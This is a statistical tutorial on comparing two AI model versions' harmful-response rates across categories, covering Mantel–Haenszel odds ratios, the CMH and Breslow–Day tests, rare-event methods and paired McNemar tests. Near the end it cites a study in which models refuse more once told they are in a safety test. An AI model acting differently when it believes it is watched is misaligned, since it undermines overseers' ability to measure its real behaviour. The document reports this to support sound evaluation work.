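Silcocks (2005), in *An easy approach to the Robins-Breslow-Greenland variance estimator*, derives the formula from the variance of the log odds ratio for a single table, which is approximately 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d and is infinite if any cell is empty. Silcocks combines these variances across tables and then replaces each table's own odds ratio with the pooled one, which removes the divisions by cell counts. Swapping the rows of every table and repeating the derivation gives a slightly different result, and the average of the two is the published formula. With a single category, the formula reduces to the sum of reciprocals above. In the example with one response per version in each category, it reduces to 1/30 + 1/60, the correct variance for paired data.

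Pooling makes the estimate much more precise because it uses all 406 harmful responses. The weapons table alone gives an interval of 0.23 to 1.05, which includes an odds ratio of 1, meaning no difference between the models. Even the fraud table alone gives 0.36 to 0.70, which is wider than the pooled interval. However, pooling assumes that the categories share one odds ratio.

### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

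The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test asks whether the data are compatible with no difference between the versions in any category. It takes the totals of each table as given. In the cybercrime category, 124 of the 800 responses are harmful. If the version made no difference, the new version's 400 responses would be like a random draw from the 800, and the number of harmful ones among them would follow a hypergeometric distribution, with

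E(a) = (a + b)(a + c) / N

Var(a) = (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) / [N²(N − 1)]

| Category | Harmful, new version (a) | Expected if no difference | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 44 | 62.0 | 26.23 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 30.5 | 14.10 |
| Weapons | 10 | 15.0 | 7.23 |
| Fraud | 71 | 95.5 | 36.40 |
| Total | 146 | 203.0 | 83.96 |

The statistic is the squared difference between the observed and expected totals, divided by the total variance:

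CMH = (146 − 203)² / 83.96 ≈ 38.7

If the versions did not differ, this statistic would follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, and a value this large would occur less than once in a billion evaluations. Some analysts apply a continuity correction, which subtracts 0.5 from the difference of 57 before squaring and gives 38.0. Breslow and Day recommend the correction because it brings the p-value closer to that of an exact test, but they acknowledge that other statisticians disagree. The correction matters only when failures are few, and an evaluator should state whether the software applied it.

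The difference of 57 is also the difference between the two sums in the pooled odds ratio, 113.65 and 56.65, because a − E(a) always equals (ad − bc)/N. As Mantel and Haenszel pointed out, the test statistic is therefore zero exactly when the pooled odds ratio is 1.

Qiu and colleagues explain that the CMH test is equivalent to a score test in a logistic regression with one intercept per category. A score test requires fitting only the model in which the versions do not differ. The CMH test's chi-square approximation holds for a few large categories and for many small ones, whereas the usual Wald and likelihood-ratio tests from the same regression need large categories.

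The test adds up the differences between observed and expected counts before squaring, so 18 fewer harmful responses than expected in one category can cancel 18 more than expected in another. According to the SAS manual, the test has little power when the effect runs in opposite directions across categories. A non-significant result may mean that nothing changed, or that some categories improved while others got worse.

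### Why the totals give a different odds ratio

Adding the four tables together gives 146 harmful responses in 1,600 for the new version and 260 in 1,600 for the old. The odds ratio from these totals is (146 × 1,340) / (1,454 × 260), or 0.518. This is higher than every category's odds ratio, which range from 0.487 to 0.504, even though both versions were tested on the same mix of categories. The cause is non-collapsibility, as in the balanced fraud-and-weapons example.

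*Collapsibility in case-control studies* (Pearce, 2026) traces this to the denominator of the odds. That denominator is the number of safe responses, which falls with each failure, whereas the denominator of a rate is the total number of responses, which stays the same. Fraud makes up 25% of each version's prompts, but 22.6% of the new version's safe responses and only 20.9% of the old version's. A version's overall odds are an average of its category odds, weighted by each category's share of its safe responses. The old version's average therefore gives fraud, its worst category, less weight than the new version's does, which lowers the old version's overall odds and moves the odds ratio towards 1.

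More data would not close the gap. *Making apples from oranges* notes that the gap also appears in an ideal randomised trial of any size, provided that the adjustment variable helps to predict the outcome. Because the gap can appear without confounding, Pearce warns against the common practice of adjusting for a variable only if doing so changes the odds ratio.

The effect is usually small. In Pearce's example, 22.5% of people have the outcome, and the odds ratio is 2.43 from the totals and 2.50 after adjustment. The effect can be large when some groups rarely have the outcome and others nearly always do. Mantel and Haenszel described two groups of equal size in which a factor raises the percentage with the outcome from 1 to 5 in one group and from 95 to 99 in the other. The odds ratio is about 5.2 in each group, but the overall percentages are 48 without the factor and 52 with it, which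 give an odds ratio of 1.17.

Jailbreak tests can come close to this situation. Suppose an old model failed on 6% of prompts using one attack technique and on 91% of an equal number using another, roughly the extremes in Yang and colleagues' data. If a new model had half the odds of failing under each technique, the odds ratio from the totals would be 0.81 instead of 0.5. A report should therefore state whether its odds ratio comes from the totals or from within the categories. Risk differences and risk ratios do not have this problem. In the four-category example, the Mantel–Haenszel risk ratio and the risk ratio from the totals are both 0.56.

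### Rare failures and empty cells

A category in which neither version fails drops out of the CMH test as well as the pooled odds ratio, because the count a, its expected value and its variance are all zero. The category is still evidence about the failure rates, since a version with no failures in 400 responses has a 95% upper limit of about 0.75% on its rate. An evaluator should report those counts separately so that readers know the pooled odds ratio ignores the category.

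A category still contributes to the pooled odds ratio if only one version has no failures. If the new version had given no harmful responses to the weapons prompts, ad/N would be 0 and bc/N would be 10, and the pooled odds ratio would fall from 0.498 to 0.456. Woolf's method can't use this table without adjustment, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to every cell, but Breslow and Day advise against this for general use because the bias becomes unacceptable with many small strata.

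The Mantel–Haenszel formula doesn't need 0.5 added to each cell, and adding it can substantially distort the estimate. Suppose there are 30 categories with 25 responses per version in each. Only the old version fails, once in each of 12 categories. Only the new version fails, once in each of another six, and neither fails in the remaining 12. The pooled odds ratio is 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 1.33. Adding 0.5 to every cell of the 18 tables with a failure changes the estimate to 0.71, and adding it to the other 12 tables as well changes it to 0.77. The ratio moves towards 1 because each addition gives both versions the same extra half a failure.

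Many medical reviewers have made this mistake. Ades, Caldwell and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews*, discuss a survey of 885 meta-analyses that included studies with empty cells. In 64% of them, the reviewers used the Mantel–Haenszel method in RevMan, the software of the medical review organisation Cochrane, which adds 0.5 by default. The survey found that about 30% of the odds ratios were off by 25% or more. Ades and colleagues call the procedure "frankly *incorrect*". Evaluators who use meta-analysis software should check its default setting.

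The pooled odds ratio is undefined when bc/N is zero in every category, usually because the old version never fails. If instead the new version never fails and the old one does, the pooled odds ratio is 0, and the variance formula can't be used because it divides by ΣR, which is zero.

An exact method can still give a limit. It holds the totals of every table fixed, as the CMH test does, and calculates the probability of each possible number of failures by the new version. Suppose the old version fails six times and the new one never fails, with equal numbers of responses. When failures are rare and the true odds ratio is ψ, the probability that all six failures came from the old version is about 1/(1 + ψ)⁶. This equals 5% when ψ is 0.65, so the exact 95% interval, by the convention SAS uses, runs from 0 to about 0.65. Exact intervals are conservative, meaning they contain the true value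 at least 95% of the time and often more. They also assume that the odds ratio is the same in every category.

The Mantel–Fleiss check indicates whether the ordinary CMH p-value is accurate enough. The evaluator finds the smallest and largest totals of a that the fixed row and column totals allow, then checks that the expected total is at least 5 away from both. In the main example, the total can range from 0 to 406 and its expected value is 203, so the approximation is safe. When both versions give equally many responses and fail less than half the time, the expected total is half of all the failures, so the check requires at least ten failures across all categories and both versions. StatsDirect's *Mantel-Haenszel Test and Odds Ratio Meta-analysis*, a software help page, instead suggests exact results, especially when some categories have fewer than about 15 observations. The Mantel–Fleiss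 check is more useful for safety data, because a category can have 400 responses and only one failure.

Kim, Troxel and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of multicenter clinical trials with very low event rates*, advise against using the Mantel–Haenszel method for rare outcomes. They had run a trial in which only 80 of 6,006 smokers, spread over 54 companies, quit. They then simulated trials with 5 to 100 centres and found that the Mantel–Haenszel method had less power than a random-intercept model, which is a logistic regression that treats the centres' baseline rates as draws from one normal distribution. In one set of simulations with 1,000 participants at 100 centres, power was 78.0% for Mantel–Haenszel and 80.7% for the random-intercept model.

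Kim and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their advice suggests. In simulations with no true effect, five centres and 200 participants, the Mantel–Haenszel test gave false positives 3.0% of the time instead of 5%, yet its confidence intervals were as accurate as the random-intercept model's. The R function they used applies the continuity correction by default, which probably explains the low false-positive rate. They also reanalysed their smoking trial and reported that the Mantel–Haenszel estimates differed clearly from the others, but the only large discrepancy is an odds ratio of 1.95 where the random-intercept model gives 0.51. Since 1/0.51 is 1.96, someone probably swapped the two groups. As they acknowledge, they also generated the simulated data from a random-intercept model, which favours that method.

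When failure rates are below about 1%, another option is the Peto odds ratio, which reuses the quantities from the CMH test:

OR_Peto = exp(Σ[a − E(a)] / ΣVar(a)) = exp(−57 / 83.96) ≈ 0.507

*Applications of simple and accessible methods for meta-analysis involving rare events* (Hodkinson and Kontopantelis, 2021) summarises Cochrane's advice, which favours Peto's method when event rates are below 1%, especially if the groups are similar in size and the effect is small. Above 1%, Cochrane favours logistic regression, exact methods or the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio without 0.5 added to the cell counts. In the example with 30 small categories and failure rates of 0.8% and 1.6%, the Peto odds ratio is 0.51 and the Mantel–Haenszel odds ratio is 0.50. This difference is far smaller than the width of the confidence interval, because there are only 18 failures.

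## Testing whether the categories share one odds ratio

In the four-category example, every category's odds ratio was close to 0.5, so one number summarized them well. Now suppose the new version fails on 24 of its 400 weapons prompts and the old version on 8, while the other three categories stay the same.

| Category | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
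| Cybercrime | 80 of 400 (20%) | 44 of 400 (11%) | 0.49 |
| Self-harm | 40 of 400 (10%) | 21 of 400 (5.25%) | 0.50 |
| Weapons | 8 of 400 (2%) | 24 of 400 (6%) | 3.13 |
| Fraud | 120 of 400 (30%) | 71 of 400 (17.75%) | 0.50 |

The pooled odds ratio is 0.59, with a 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.73. The CMH statistic is about 22.9, and if the two versions did not differ, a value at least that large would occur only about twice in a million times. Both results suggest a clear improvement, yet the weapons failure rate has tripled. The weapons category has only 3.5% of the weight in the pooled odds ratio because the old version rarely failed there.

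The Breslow–Day test checks whether the observed odds ratios differ across categories by more than chance could plausibly produce if the true odds ratio were the same in every category.

### Calculating the Breslow–Day statistic

The test compares each category's count with the count that the pooled odds ratio would predict. In the weapons table, 32 of the 800 responses are harmful. If the new version gave A of them, the old version gave 32 − A, and the two safe counts are 400 − A and 368 + A. The fitted count is the value of A that makes this table's odds ratio equal the pooled one:

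A(368 + A) / [(400 − A)(32 − A)] = 0.5913

For any table with n₁ responses from the new version, n₀ from the old version and m harmful responses in total, multiplying out gives a quadratic equation in A, where ψ is the pooled odds ratio:

(1 − ψ)A² + [n₀ − m + ψ(n₁ + m)]A − ψn₁m = 0

Only one of the two solutions leaves all four cells positive. For weapons it is 12.05, so the fitted table has about 12 harmful and 388 safe responses from the new version, and 20 harmful and 380 safe from the old. (With ψ = 1 the squared term vanishes and A is the expected count from the CMH test, here 16.)

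The next step is to work out how far the observed count would typically stray from the fitted one. Breslow and Day use a large-sample variance built from the four fitted cells A, B, C and D:

Var = 1 / (1/A + 1/B + 1/C + 1/D)

For weapons this is 7.23. The safe cells are so large that their reciprocals barely matter, so the variance depends almost entirely on the two harmful counts. The statistic then adds up the squared gaps, each divided by its variance:

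X² = Σ (a − A)² / Var

| Category | Observed (a) | Fitted (A) | Gap | Variance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 44 | 48.43 | −4.43 | 25.12 | 0.78 |
| Self-harm | 21 | 23.23 | −2.23 | 13.34 | 0.37 |
| Weapons | 24 | 12.05 | 11.95 | 7.23 | 19.77 |
| Fraud | 71 | 76.60 | −5.60 | 35.22 | 0.89 |
| Total | 160 | 160.30 | −0.30 | 80.92 | 21.8 |

If the categories shared one odds ratio, the statistic would approximately follow a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories because the pooled odds ratio is estimated from the same data. A value of 21.8 has a p-value of about 0.00007. In the original example, where the weapons odds ratio is 0.49, the statistic is about 0.01.

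Because the gaps are squared, the statistic doesn't show whether a category improved less than the others or got worse. To tell which, the evaluator has to look at the contributions and the category odds ratios. Here weapons contributes 19.8 of the statistic's 21.8, and its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 7.0, entirely above 1. The other three gaps are negative only because including weapons raises the pooled odds ratio from 0.50 to 0.59.

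If neither version fails in a category, the gap and variance are both zero, so the category's contribution is undefined. The evaluator has to remove it before running the test and count the degrees of freedom from the remaining categories.

### Tarone's correction

The fitted counts in the table add up to 160.3, although the new version gave 160 harmful responses. The sums would match exactly if the pooled odds ratio were the maximum-likelihood estimate from a logistic regression. The Mantel–Haenszel estimate is slightly less precise, which makes the Breslow–Day statistic slightly too large on average. Tarone (1985), in *On Heterogeneity Tests Based on Efficient Scores*, derived a correction for tests of this kind that use such an estimate. For the Breslow–Day test, it subtracts a term based on the leftover gap:

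X²(Tarone) = X² − [Σ(a − A)]² / ΣVar

In the example the correction is 0.30² / 80.92, or about 0.001. It is equally small in the worked examples of *Stratified-Adjusted Analysis for Two Independent Groups*, a chapter of John Lachin's textbook *Biostatistical Methods*, where it changes one statistic from 4.626 to 4.625. According to the chapter, Breslow later recommended the corrected version, though the correction is often negligible. An evaluator may as well use it, but it is unlikely to change a conclusion.

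### How much the test can miss

Suppose the evaluator had run only 100 prompts per category instead of 400, with nearly the same failure rates.

| Category | Old version, harmful | New version, harmful | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 20 of 100 | 11 of 100 | 0.19 |
| Self-harm | 10 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 0.15 |
| Weapons | 2 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 4.95 |
| Fraud | 30 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 0.18 |

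The pooled odds ratio is still 0.59 and the weapons failure rate has still tripled, but the Breslow–Day statistic is now about 5.5, with a p-value of about 0.14. At the usual 5% level, the test does not reject a shared odds ratio across categories. This test set has 400 prompts, about as many as HarmBench.

If the true failure rates were those of the larger example, an evaluator with 100 responses per version in each category would have slightly less than a 50% chance of getting a significant result. With about 200, the chance would rise to 80%.

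Smaller differences are even harder to detect. For example, with 400 responses per version in each category again, the odds of failure might halve in every category except weapons, where both versions fail on 20 prompts. The statistic is then 4.1 and the p-value is about 0.25. If those were the true rates, the test would reject a common odds ratio only a little more than a third of the time.

Bagheri, Ayatollahi and Jafari (2011), in *Comparison of three tests of homogeneity of odds ratios in multicenter trials*, used simulation to measure the power of the Breslow–Day test and two alternatives. They generated 1,000 datasets for each of many trial designs, with the treatment effect varying randomly between centres. With four centres and the mildest variation, the Breslow–Day test detected the variation in 22% of datasets when each centre had 20 patients per treatment, 47% when it had 50, and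 70% when it had 100. With eight centres, the figures rose to 37%, 72% and 92%. The two alternatives had less power in nearly every setting.

Those figures are probably optimistic for a safety evaluation. In a typical simulated centre, the outcome occurred in about 27% of patients under one treatment and 50% under the other, but models fail much less often on many kinds of prompt. Real harm categories also differ in size. When one of four simulated centres had five times as many patients as each of the others, and the total number of patients stayed the same, the Breslow–Day test lost about a sixth of its power on average.

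It is therefore risky to pool the categories whenever the test gives a p-value above 0.05 and report them separately otherwise. Kabaila and Tissera (2011), in *Effect of a preliminary test of homogeneity of stratum-specific odds ratios*, examined this two-stage procedure with two strata and sample sizes from a study of coffee and heart attacks in about 2,500 people. They used Woolf's method for both the test and the confidence intervals. If the test was not significant, both strata received the pooled interval; otherwise, each received its own. The intervals were supposed to contain both true odds ratios 95% of the time, but in the worst case they did so only about 13% of the time. Without the preliminary test, the figure never fell noticeably below 95%.

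In that worst case, the true odds ratios were about 1.5 in one stratum and 1 in the other, and only 2% of people in the second stratum had been exposed to the supposed cause, so the test had only about a 14% chance of detecting the difference. When it missed the difference, the interval for the second stratum was centred near 1.5 and usually excluded the true value. A harm category with rare failures presents much the same problem. Kabaila and Tissera also found poor coverage under less extreme conditions. They showed that larger samples do not remove the problem, because there is always some difference just small enough for the test to miss and large enough to make the pooled interval wrong.

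### More focused versions of the test

The test has low power partly because it allows for every possible pattern of differences among the categories, and each extra degree of freedom raises the value the statistic must reach to be significant. Breslow and Day offer two alternatives for an evaluator who has a particular pattern in mind.

One option is to sort the categories into groups that might differ from each other. Within each group, the evaluator sums the gaps, squares the total, and divides it by the summed variance. Adding the results over the groups gives the test statistic, which has one fewer degree of freedom than the number of groups. In the 100-prompt example, comparing weapons with the other three categories again gives a statistic of 5.5, but on one degree of freedom instead of three, so the p-value falls from 0.14 to 0.02.

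This p-value is valid only if the evaluator decided to single out weapons before seeing the results, perhaps because the new version's training included more chemistry. An evaluator who picks the most unusual of the four categories after seeing the results has in effect run four tests. A simple correction is to multiply the p-value by four, which gives 0.08.

The other alternative suits categories with a natural order. Suppose an evaluator sorts prompts into four tiers of severity, with 400 responses per version in each. The old version fails 40 times in every tier. The new version fails 18 times in the mildest tier, then 24, 30 and 38 times as severity rises, so the odds ratio climbs from 0.42 to 0.94 and the improvement nearly vanishes where it matters most. The Breslow–Day statistic is 5.0 (p about 0.17), and it would be the same if the tiers were in any other order. Breslow and Day's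 trend test uses the order. It multiplies each gap by the tier's number, from 1 to 4, before adding them up:

X²(trend) = [Σx(a − A)]² / [Σx²Var − (ΣxVar)² / ΣVar]

With the continuity correction they recommend for equally spaced scores, the test statistic is 4.7 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.03.

### Very large samples

The opposite problem appears with enough data. An automated test might easily produce 20,000 responses from each version in each of four categories.

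| Category | Old version | New version | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | 20% | 10.5% | 0.47 |
| Self-harm | 10% | 5.5% | 0.52 |
| Weapons | 5% | 2.7% | 0.53 |
| Fraud | 30% | 18.5% | 0.53 |

The Breslow–Day statistic is about 11.6 and the p-value about 0.009, so the test rejects a common odds ratio. But the odds of a harmful response have fallen by about half in every category, and the difference between odds ratios of 0.47 and 0.53 is unlikely to change a decision. With the same rates but only 1,000 responses per version in each category, the statistic would be 0.6 and the p-value 0.90.

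When the observed rates stay the same, the Breslow–Day statistic grows in proportion to the number of responses. True odds ratios are hardly ever exactly equal, so a large enough test set will nearly always show that they differ. The p-value depends on both the number of responses and how much the odds ratios differ across categories, and only the category odds ratios and their intervals show the size of that difference.

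Large samples also make the test sensitive to labelling errors. In the earlier example, an imperfect judge's false positives made two equal odds ratios look different. With 4,000 responses per version in each category, that example would give a Breslow–Day statistic of about 10 on one degree of freedom and a p-value of about 0.001. A significant result is therefore a reason to check the labels in the categories that contribute most to the statistic.

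### When failures are rare

The chi-square approximation needs a reasonable number of failures in each category. Hoehle's *Breslow-Day Test for Homogeneity of the Odds Ratios*, the help page for an R function, advises that every stratum should be fairly large and that at least 80% of the expected cell counts should exceed 5. The CMH test needs only the overall sample to be large.

The rule is less demanding for safety data than it sounds. Half of the cells count safe responses, and those counts are nearly always above 5, so up to two fifths of the harmful cells can have counts of 5 or less before the rule is broken. The 100-prompt example satisfies the rule, with 14 of 16 fitted counts above 5, but both exceptions are in the weapons category. Looking at the fitted harmful counts directly is more informative.

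When a model seldom fails, running more prompts raises the failure count only slowly. *Testing the homogeneity of risk differences with sparse count data* (2018) explains that small probabilities can make counts sparse even in large samples. At a failure rate of 0.2%, an evaluator needs 2,500 responses to expect five failures.

Jones, O'Gorman and colleagues (1989), in *A Monte Carlo investigation of homogeneity tests of the odds ratio*, compared seven tests, including the Breslow–Day test, on simulated case-control studies. They kept the total numbers of cases and controls fixed and divided them among more and more strata, with as many cases as controls in each. They recommended the Breslow–Day test for general use when the data are not sparse. They also considered the generally low power of all seven tests, especially with sparse data, one of their most important results.

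Reis, Hirji and Afifi (1999), in *Exact and asymptotic tests for homogeneity in several 2 x 2 tables*, compared six exact tests with six that rely on large-sample approximations. In small or sparse datasets, the exact tests kept their false-positive rates at or below the intended level and in some situations had slightly more power. The Breslow–Day test was among the better approximate tests. But every test had low power when the strata were small, even if the odds ratios varied a good deal.

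Reis and colleagues also found that the ordinary likelihood-ratio test rejected a common odds ratio too often. Hoehle suggests using that test on the interaction term in a logistic regression, as an alternative to the Breslow–Day test. The choice makes little difference when there are many failures. In the example with 400 responses per version in each category, the likelihood-ratio statistic is 21.3 and the Breslow–Day statistic is 21.8. The likelihood-ratio test is the worse choice when failures are rare.

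### The Q test

Researchers who combine medical studies usually use Cochran's Q to test whether the studies' odds ratios agree. Q is the sum of the squared distances between the studies' log odds ratios and their weighted average, with more precise studies given more weight. In the example with the tripled weapons failure rate, Q is 18.1.

Kulinskaya and Dollinger (2015), in *An accurate test for homogeneity of odds ratios based on Cochran's Q-statistic*, simulated sets of 5 to 40 studies, with 90 to 210 people in each study. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, the Breslow–Day test rejected a true common odds ratio between 4% and 6% of the time in nearly all settings with equal-sized studies. The standard Q test rejected far too rarely when the outcome was uncommon, for example less than 1% of the time with 45 people in each group, a 10% outcome rate and no treatment effect. It also had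 less power to detect real differences. I² is calculated from Q, so it has the same inaccuracy. One of the language-model studies described earlier used I² to check whether four models agreed.

Kulinskaya and Dollinger designed a better approximation for Q, based on a gamma distribution, but found it no better overall than the Breslow–Day test. They recommend the Breslow–Day test for routine use because it is simpler. Tarone's correction made practically no difference in their simulations.

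The tests disagreed on their one real dataset, though, which consists of 17 trials in which doctors briefly advised patients to stop smoking. In many of the trials, only 1% to 5% of patients quit. The Q test gave a p-value of 0.069, the Breslow–Day test 0.051 and the gamma version 0.037. The correct value, estimated from a million simulated datasets, was 0.033. Failure rates of 1% to 5% are common in safety tests, so an evaluator should not read much into a Breslow–Day p-value just above or below a threshold. In some simulations with small studies of unequal size, the data were so sparse that the test performed poorly or could not be calculated. Kulinskaya and Dollinger recommend their gamma version for such cases.

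### Exact tests and tests for many small tables

Zelen's exact test, which Marvin Zelen proposed in 1971, is a good choice for a few categories with rare failures. It is one of the three exact tests that Reis and colleagues recommend. Like the CMH test, it holds each table's totals fixed, but it also fixes the new version's total number of failures across all categories. With these totals fixed, if the categories share one odds ratio, the probability of each way of distributing those failures among the categories does not depend on the ratio's value. The p-value is the sum of the probabilities of the observed distribution and all others that are equally likely or less likely.

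Suppose each version gives 400 responses in each of two categories. In the first category, the old version fails seven times and the new version once. In the second, the old version fails once and the new version five times. The new version's six failures could have been split between the categories in seven ways, from none in the first to all six. Only two of the other splits are at least as unlikely as the observed one if the categories share one odds ratio, and the three together have a probability of about 0.025. The Breslow–Day statistic is 7.1 on one degree of freedom, with a p-value of 0.008, which makes the evidence against a shared odds ratio look stronger than it is. In the smoking data, the approximation made the evidence look weaker than it was.

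Zelen's 1971 paper also contained a quick approximate test, which analysts should avoid. It adds up the chi-square statistics for each table and subtracts the CMH statistic. Breslow and Day warn that the result follows a chi-square distribution only if all the odds ratios equal 1, which is seldom a safe assumption when one version is supposed to be an improvement. Mantel, Brown and Byar had already called the method invalid in their 1977 paper, *Tests for homogeneity of effect in an epidemiologic investigation*. This criticism does not apply to Zelen's exact test.

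A different test is needed when there are many small tables, such as those that come from crossing topics with attack techniques. Kung-Yee Liang and Steven Self published several in 1985. Jones and colleagues found that one of them, T4, performed best with sparse data when the tables' odds ratios varied around a common average. Another, T5, performed best when one large table had an odds ratio of 1 and many small tables had higher ones. That pattern could arise if an update left one large category unchanged but increased harmful outputs in many niche ones. Even these tests have low power, so merging the tables into a few broader categories chosen in advance may be more useful.

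All of these tests assume that the responses are independent. When both versions answer the same prompts, the evaluator needs tests for paired data.

### Software and a common coding error

In SAS, the FREQ procedure reports the Breslow–Day test when the user requests the CMH analysis, and it can also run Zelen's exact test with the keyword EQOR. In R, the DescTools function `BreslowDayTest` applies Tarone's correction only if the user sets `correct = TRUE`. The R package contingencytables also has a function for the Breslow–Day test, which includes the correction. In Python, the statsmodels method `StratifiedTable.test_equal_odds` applies the correction only if the user sets `adjust=True`.

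Some R code in circulation calculates Tarone's correction wrongly. Hoehle wrote the original function for a university lecture in 2008, and Penn State's online statistics course has distributed a copy. The final line should divide by the sum of all the categories' variances, but it uses a variable that holds only the last category's variance. Because of this error, the Tarone-corrected results do not match those in Lachin's textbook, a mismatch noted in a comment at the top of the code. SAS's *Alternative Equation Formats* gives the formula with the summed variances, and DescTools fixed its version in 2015.

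The error rarely matters. In the main example, the faulty code subtracts 0.0026 instead of 0.0011 from a statistic of 21.8. The effect is larger if the last category has very few failures and therefore a small variance. For example, adding a fifth category with a single failure, by the old version, would make the code subtract about 0.4. Since one variance can't exceed the sum of all of them, the mistake can only make the statistic too small, which makes the categories look more consistent than they are. An evaluator can check inherited code by reordering the categories, which should leave the result exactly the same.

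## When both versions answer the same prompts, or answer them several times

The CMH test, the Breslow–Day test and the standard interval for the pooled odds ratio all treat the 800 responses in a category as independent draws. But evaluators usually send the same prompts to both versions, and a prompt that gets a harmful response from the old version is more likely than average to get one from the new version. Many evaluators also sample several responses to each prompt. Shared prompts usually make the standard tests too conservative, while repeated responses can greatly increase their false-positive rate.

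### The effect of sharing prompts

Harmful responses tend to cluster on a small number of prompts. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) collected 41,944 responses from seven models to 6,000 prompts, and 1,535 of the responses were harmful. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, and all seven did to 18. If the models had failed independently, about 1,380 prompts would have drawn a harmful response from at least one model, and almost certainly no prompt would have drawn one from all seven. Models from the same family shared some of their failures, and two versions of one model probably share more.

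This overlap makes a comparison more precise, because a risky prompt raises both versions' failure counts and leaves the difference between them almost unchanged. For n shared prompts,

Var(difference in rates) = [Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)] / n

where the covariance is positive if the versions tend to fail on the same prompts. Take the example in which the weapons failure rate tripled, and suppose that 50 of the 400 fraud prompts drew a harmful response from both versions. The failure rate on fraud fell by 12.25 percentage points. The standard error of that fall is 2.98 points if we treat the responses as independent and 2.30 if we include the covariance.

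The standard tests leave out the covariance between the two versions' results. On fraud prompts, the correlation between those results is about 0.4. If it were the same in every category and the versions did not truly differ, a CMH test at the 5% level would give a false positive about 1% of the time. With the same correlation and one odds ratio shared by all categories, a Breslow–Day test at that level on four categories would wrongly reject the shared odds ratio about 0.5% of the time. The tests are also less likely to detect a category that really did get worse.

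The loss shows up in real data. Hu and colleagues sent the same 600 prompts to six models and measured how often a response was more severe than its prompt. The rate was 9.7% for Grok 4 and 7.8% for DeepSeek-V3.1. A test for independent samples would give a p-value of about 0.26, while their paired test gave 0.099, even after correction for multiple comparisons.

### McNemar's test

That paired test was McNemar's, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the discordant prompts, those on which exactly one version gives a harmful response. The CMH test becomes McNemar's test when every prompt is its own stratum with one response from each version.

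Let f be the number of prompts on which only the new version fails and g the number on which only the old version does. Each of these prompts adds 1/2 to one of the two sums in the Mantel–Haenszel formula, and the halves cancel, as in the earlier example where counts of 30 and 60 gave an odds ratio of 0.5:

OR_paired = f / g

In the CMH test, each discordant prompt has an expected count of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4, so

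CMH = [f − (f + g)/2]² / [(f + g)/4] = (f − g)² / (f + g)

which is McNemar's statistic. Here are assumed pairings for the example, consistent with the failure counts in its category tables. The last two columns belong to a test of whether the categories agree.

| Category | Both harmful | Only new harmful (f) | Only old harmful (g) | f / g | Expected f | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
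| Cybercrime | 30 | 14 | 50 | 0.28 | 19.0 | 1.8 |
| Self-harm | 12 | 9 | 28 | 0.32 | 11.0 | 0.5 |
| Weapons | 4 | 20 | 4 | 5.00 | 7.1 | 33.2 |
| Fraud | 50 | 21 | 70 | 0.30 | 27.0 | 1.9 |
| Total | 96 | 64 | 152 | 0.42 | 64 | 37.4 |

The paired odds ratio is 64/152, or 0.42, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.56. McNemar's statistic is 88²/216, or about 35.9, compared with 22.9 from the CMH test on the category tables. Since each prompt belongs to one category, stratifying by prompt also adjusts for category.

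An exact test is better when there are few discordant prompts. If the versions do not differ, either one is equally likely to have produced the harmful output on a discordant prompt, so the p-value comes from the binomial distribution. In the matched-data chapter of their textbook for the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), Breslow and Day advise using the exact test when either discordant count is below ten. The weapons category's discordant counts of 20 and 4 give an exact p-value of about 0.0015.

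A reader can't calculate a paired test from the failure rates alone. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* reports a p-value of 0.377 for cybercrime from a test for independent samples, although both variants answered the same 67 prompts. One variant complied with 29 of them and the other with 24. If the 24 prompts were all among the 29, only five prompts were discordant and the exact McNemar p-value is 0.06. If the two sets did not overlap, 53 prompts were discordant and the p-value is 0.58. An evaluator should therefore publish the discordant counts for each category.

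Some recent studies use the paired method. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports both McNemar's test and the ratio of discordant counts for models given the same 164 programming problems. Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) used McNemar's test in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* to check whether models refuse more harmful requests after being told they are in a safety test. The refusal rate rose in all 24 combinations of model and language, by 13.8 percentage points on average, and the rise was significant in 23.

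### Whether the categories agree

The Breslow–Day test does not work with one stratum per prompt, because each table holds only two responses. The evaluator can use the discordant counts instead. Suppose that for any given prompt, the new version's odds of a harmful response are ψ times the old version's. If exactly one version fails on that prompt, the probability that it is the new one is ψ/(1 + ψ). A common ψ would make this probability the same in every category, which the evaluator can check with an ordinary Pearson chi-square test on the 4×2 table of discordant counts.

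Overall, the new version fails on 64 of the 216 discordant prompts, or 29.6%. At that rate, it would fail on about 7 of the 24 discordant weapons prompts, but it fails on 20. The test statistic is 37.4 on three degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The Breslow–Day statistic for the same responses is 21.8.

The gain matters more in a small evaluation. In the version of the example with 100 prompts per category, the Breslow–Day test gave a p-value of 0.14. Suppose the discordant counts there are 4 and 13 for cybercrime, 2 and 7 for self-harm, 5 and 1 for weapons, and 5 and 17 for fraud. The paired statistic is then 9.3, with a p-value of about 0.025. But two of the expected counts are below 3, so an exact test would be safer. *Testing homogeneity of stratum effects in stratified paired binary data* develops a formal extension of McNemar's test for this design and reports that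 the extension kept its false-positive rate at the intended level in simulations.

### Two odds ratios from the same responses

The paired odds ratio of 0.42 and the category-level odds ratio of 0.59 are both correct and come from the same 3,200 responses. In the cybercrime table, the product ad is 44 × 320, or 14,080, which is the number of ways to match a harmful response from the new version with a safe one from the old version. Only 14 of those matches involve the same prompt. The category-level odds ratio therefore compares the two versions' failure rates across a whole category, while the paired odds ratio compares their responses to the same prompt.

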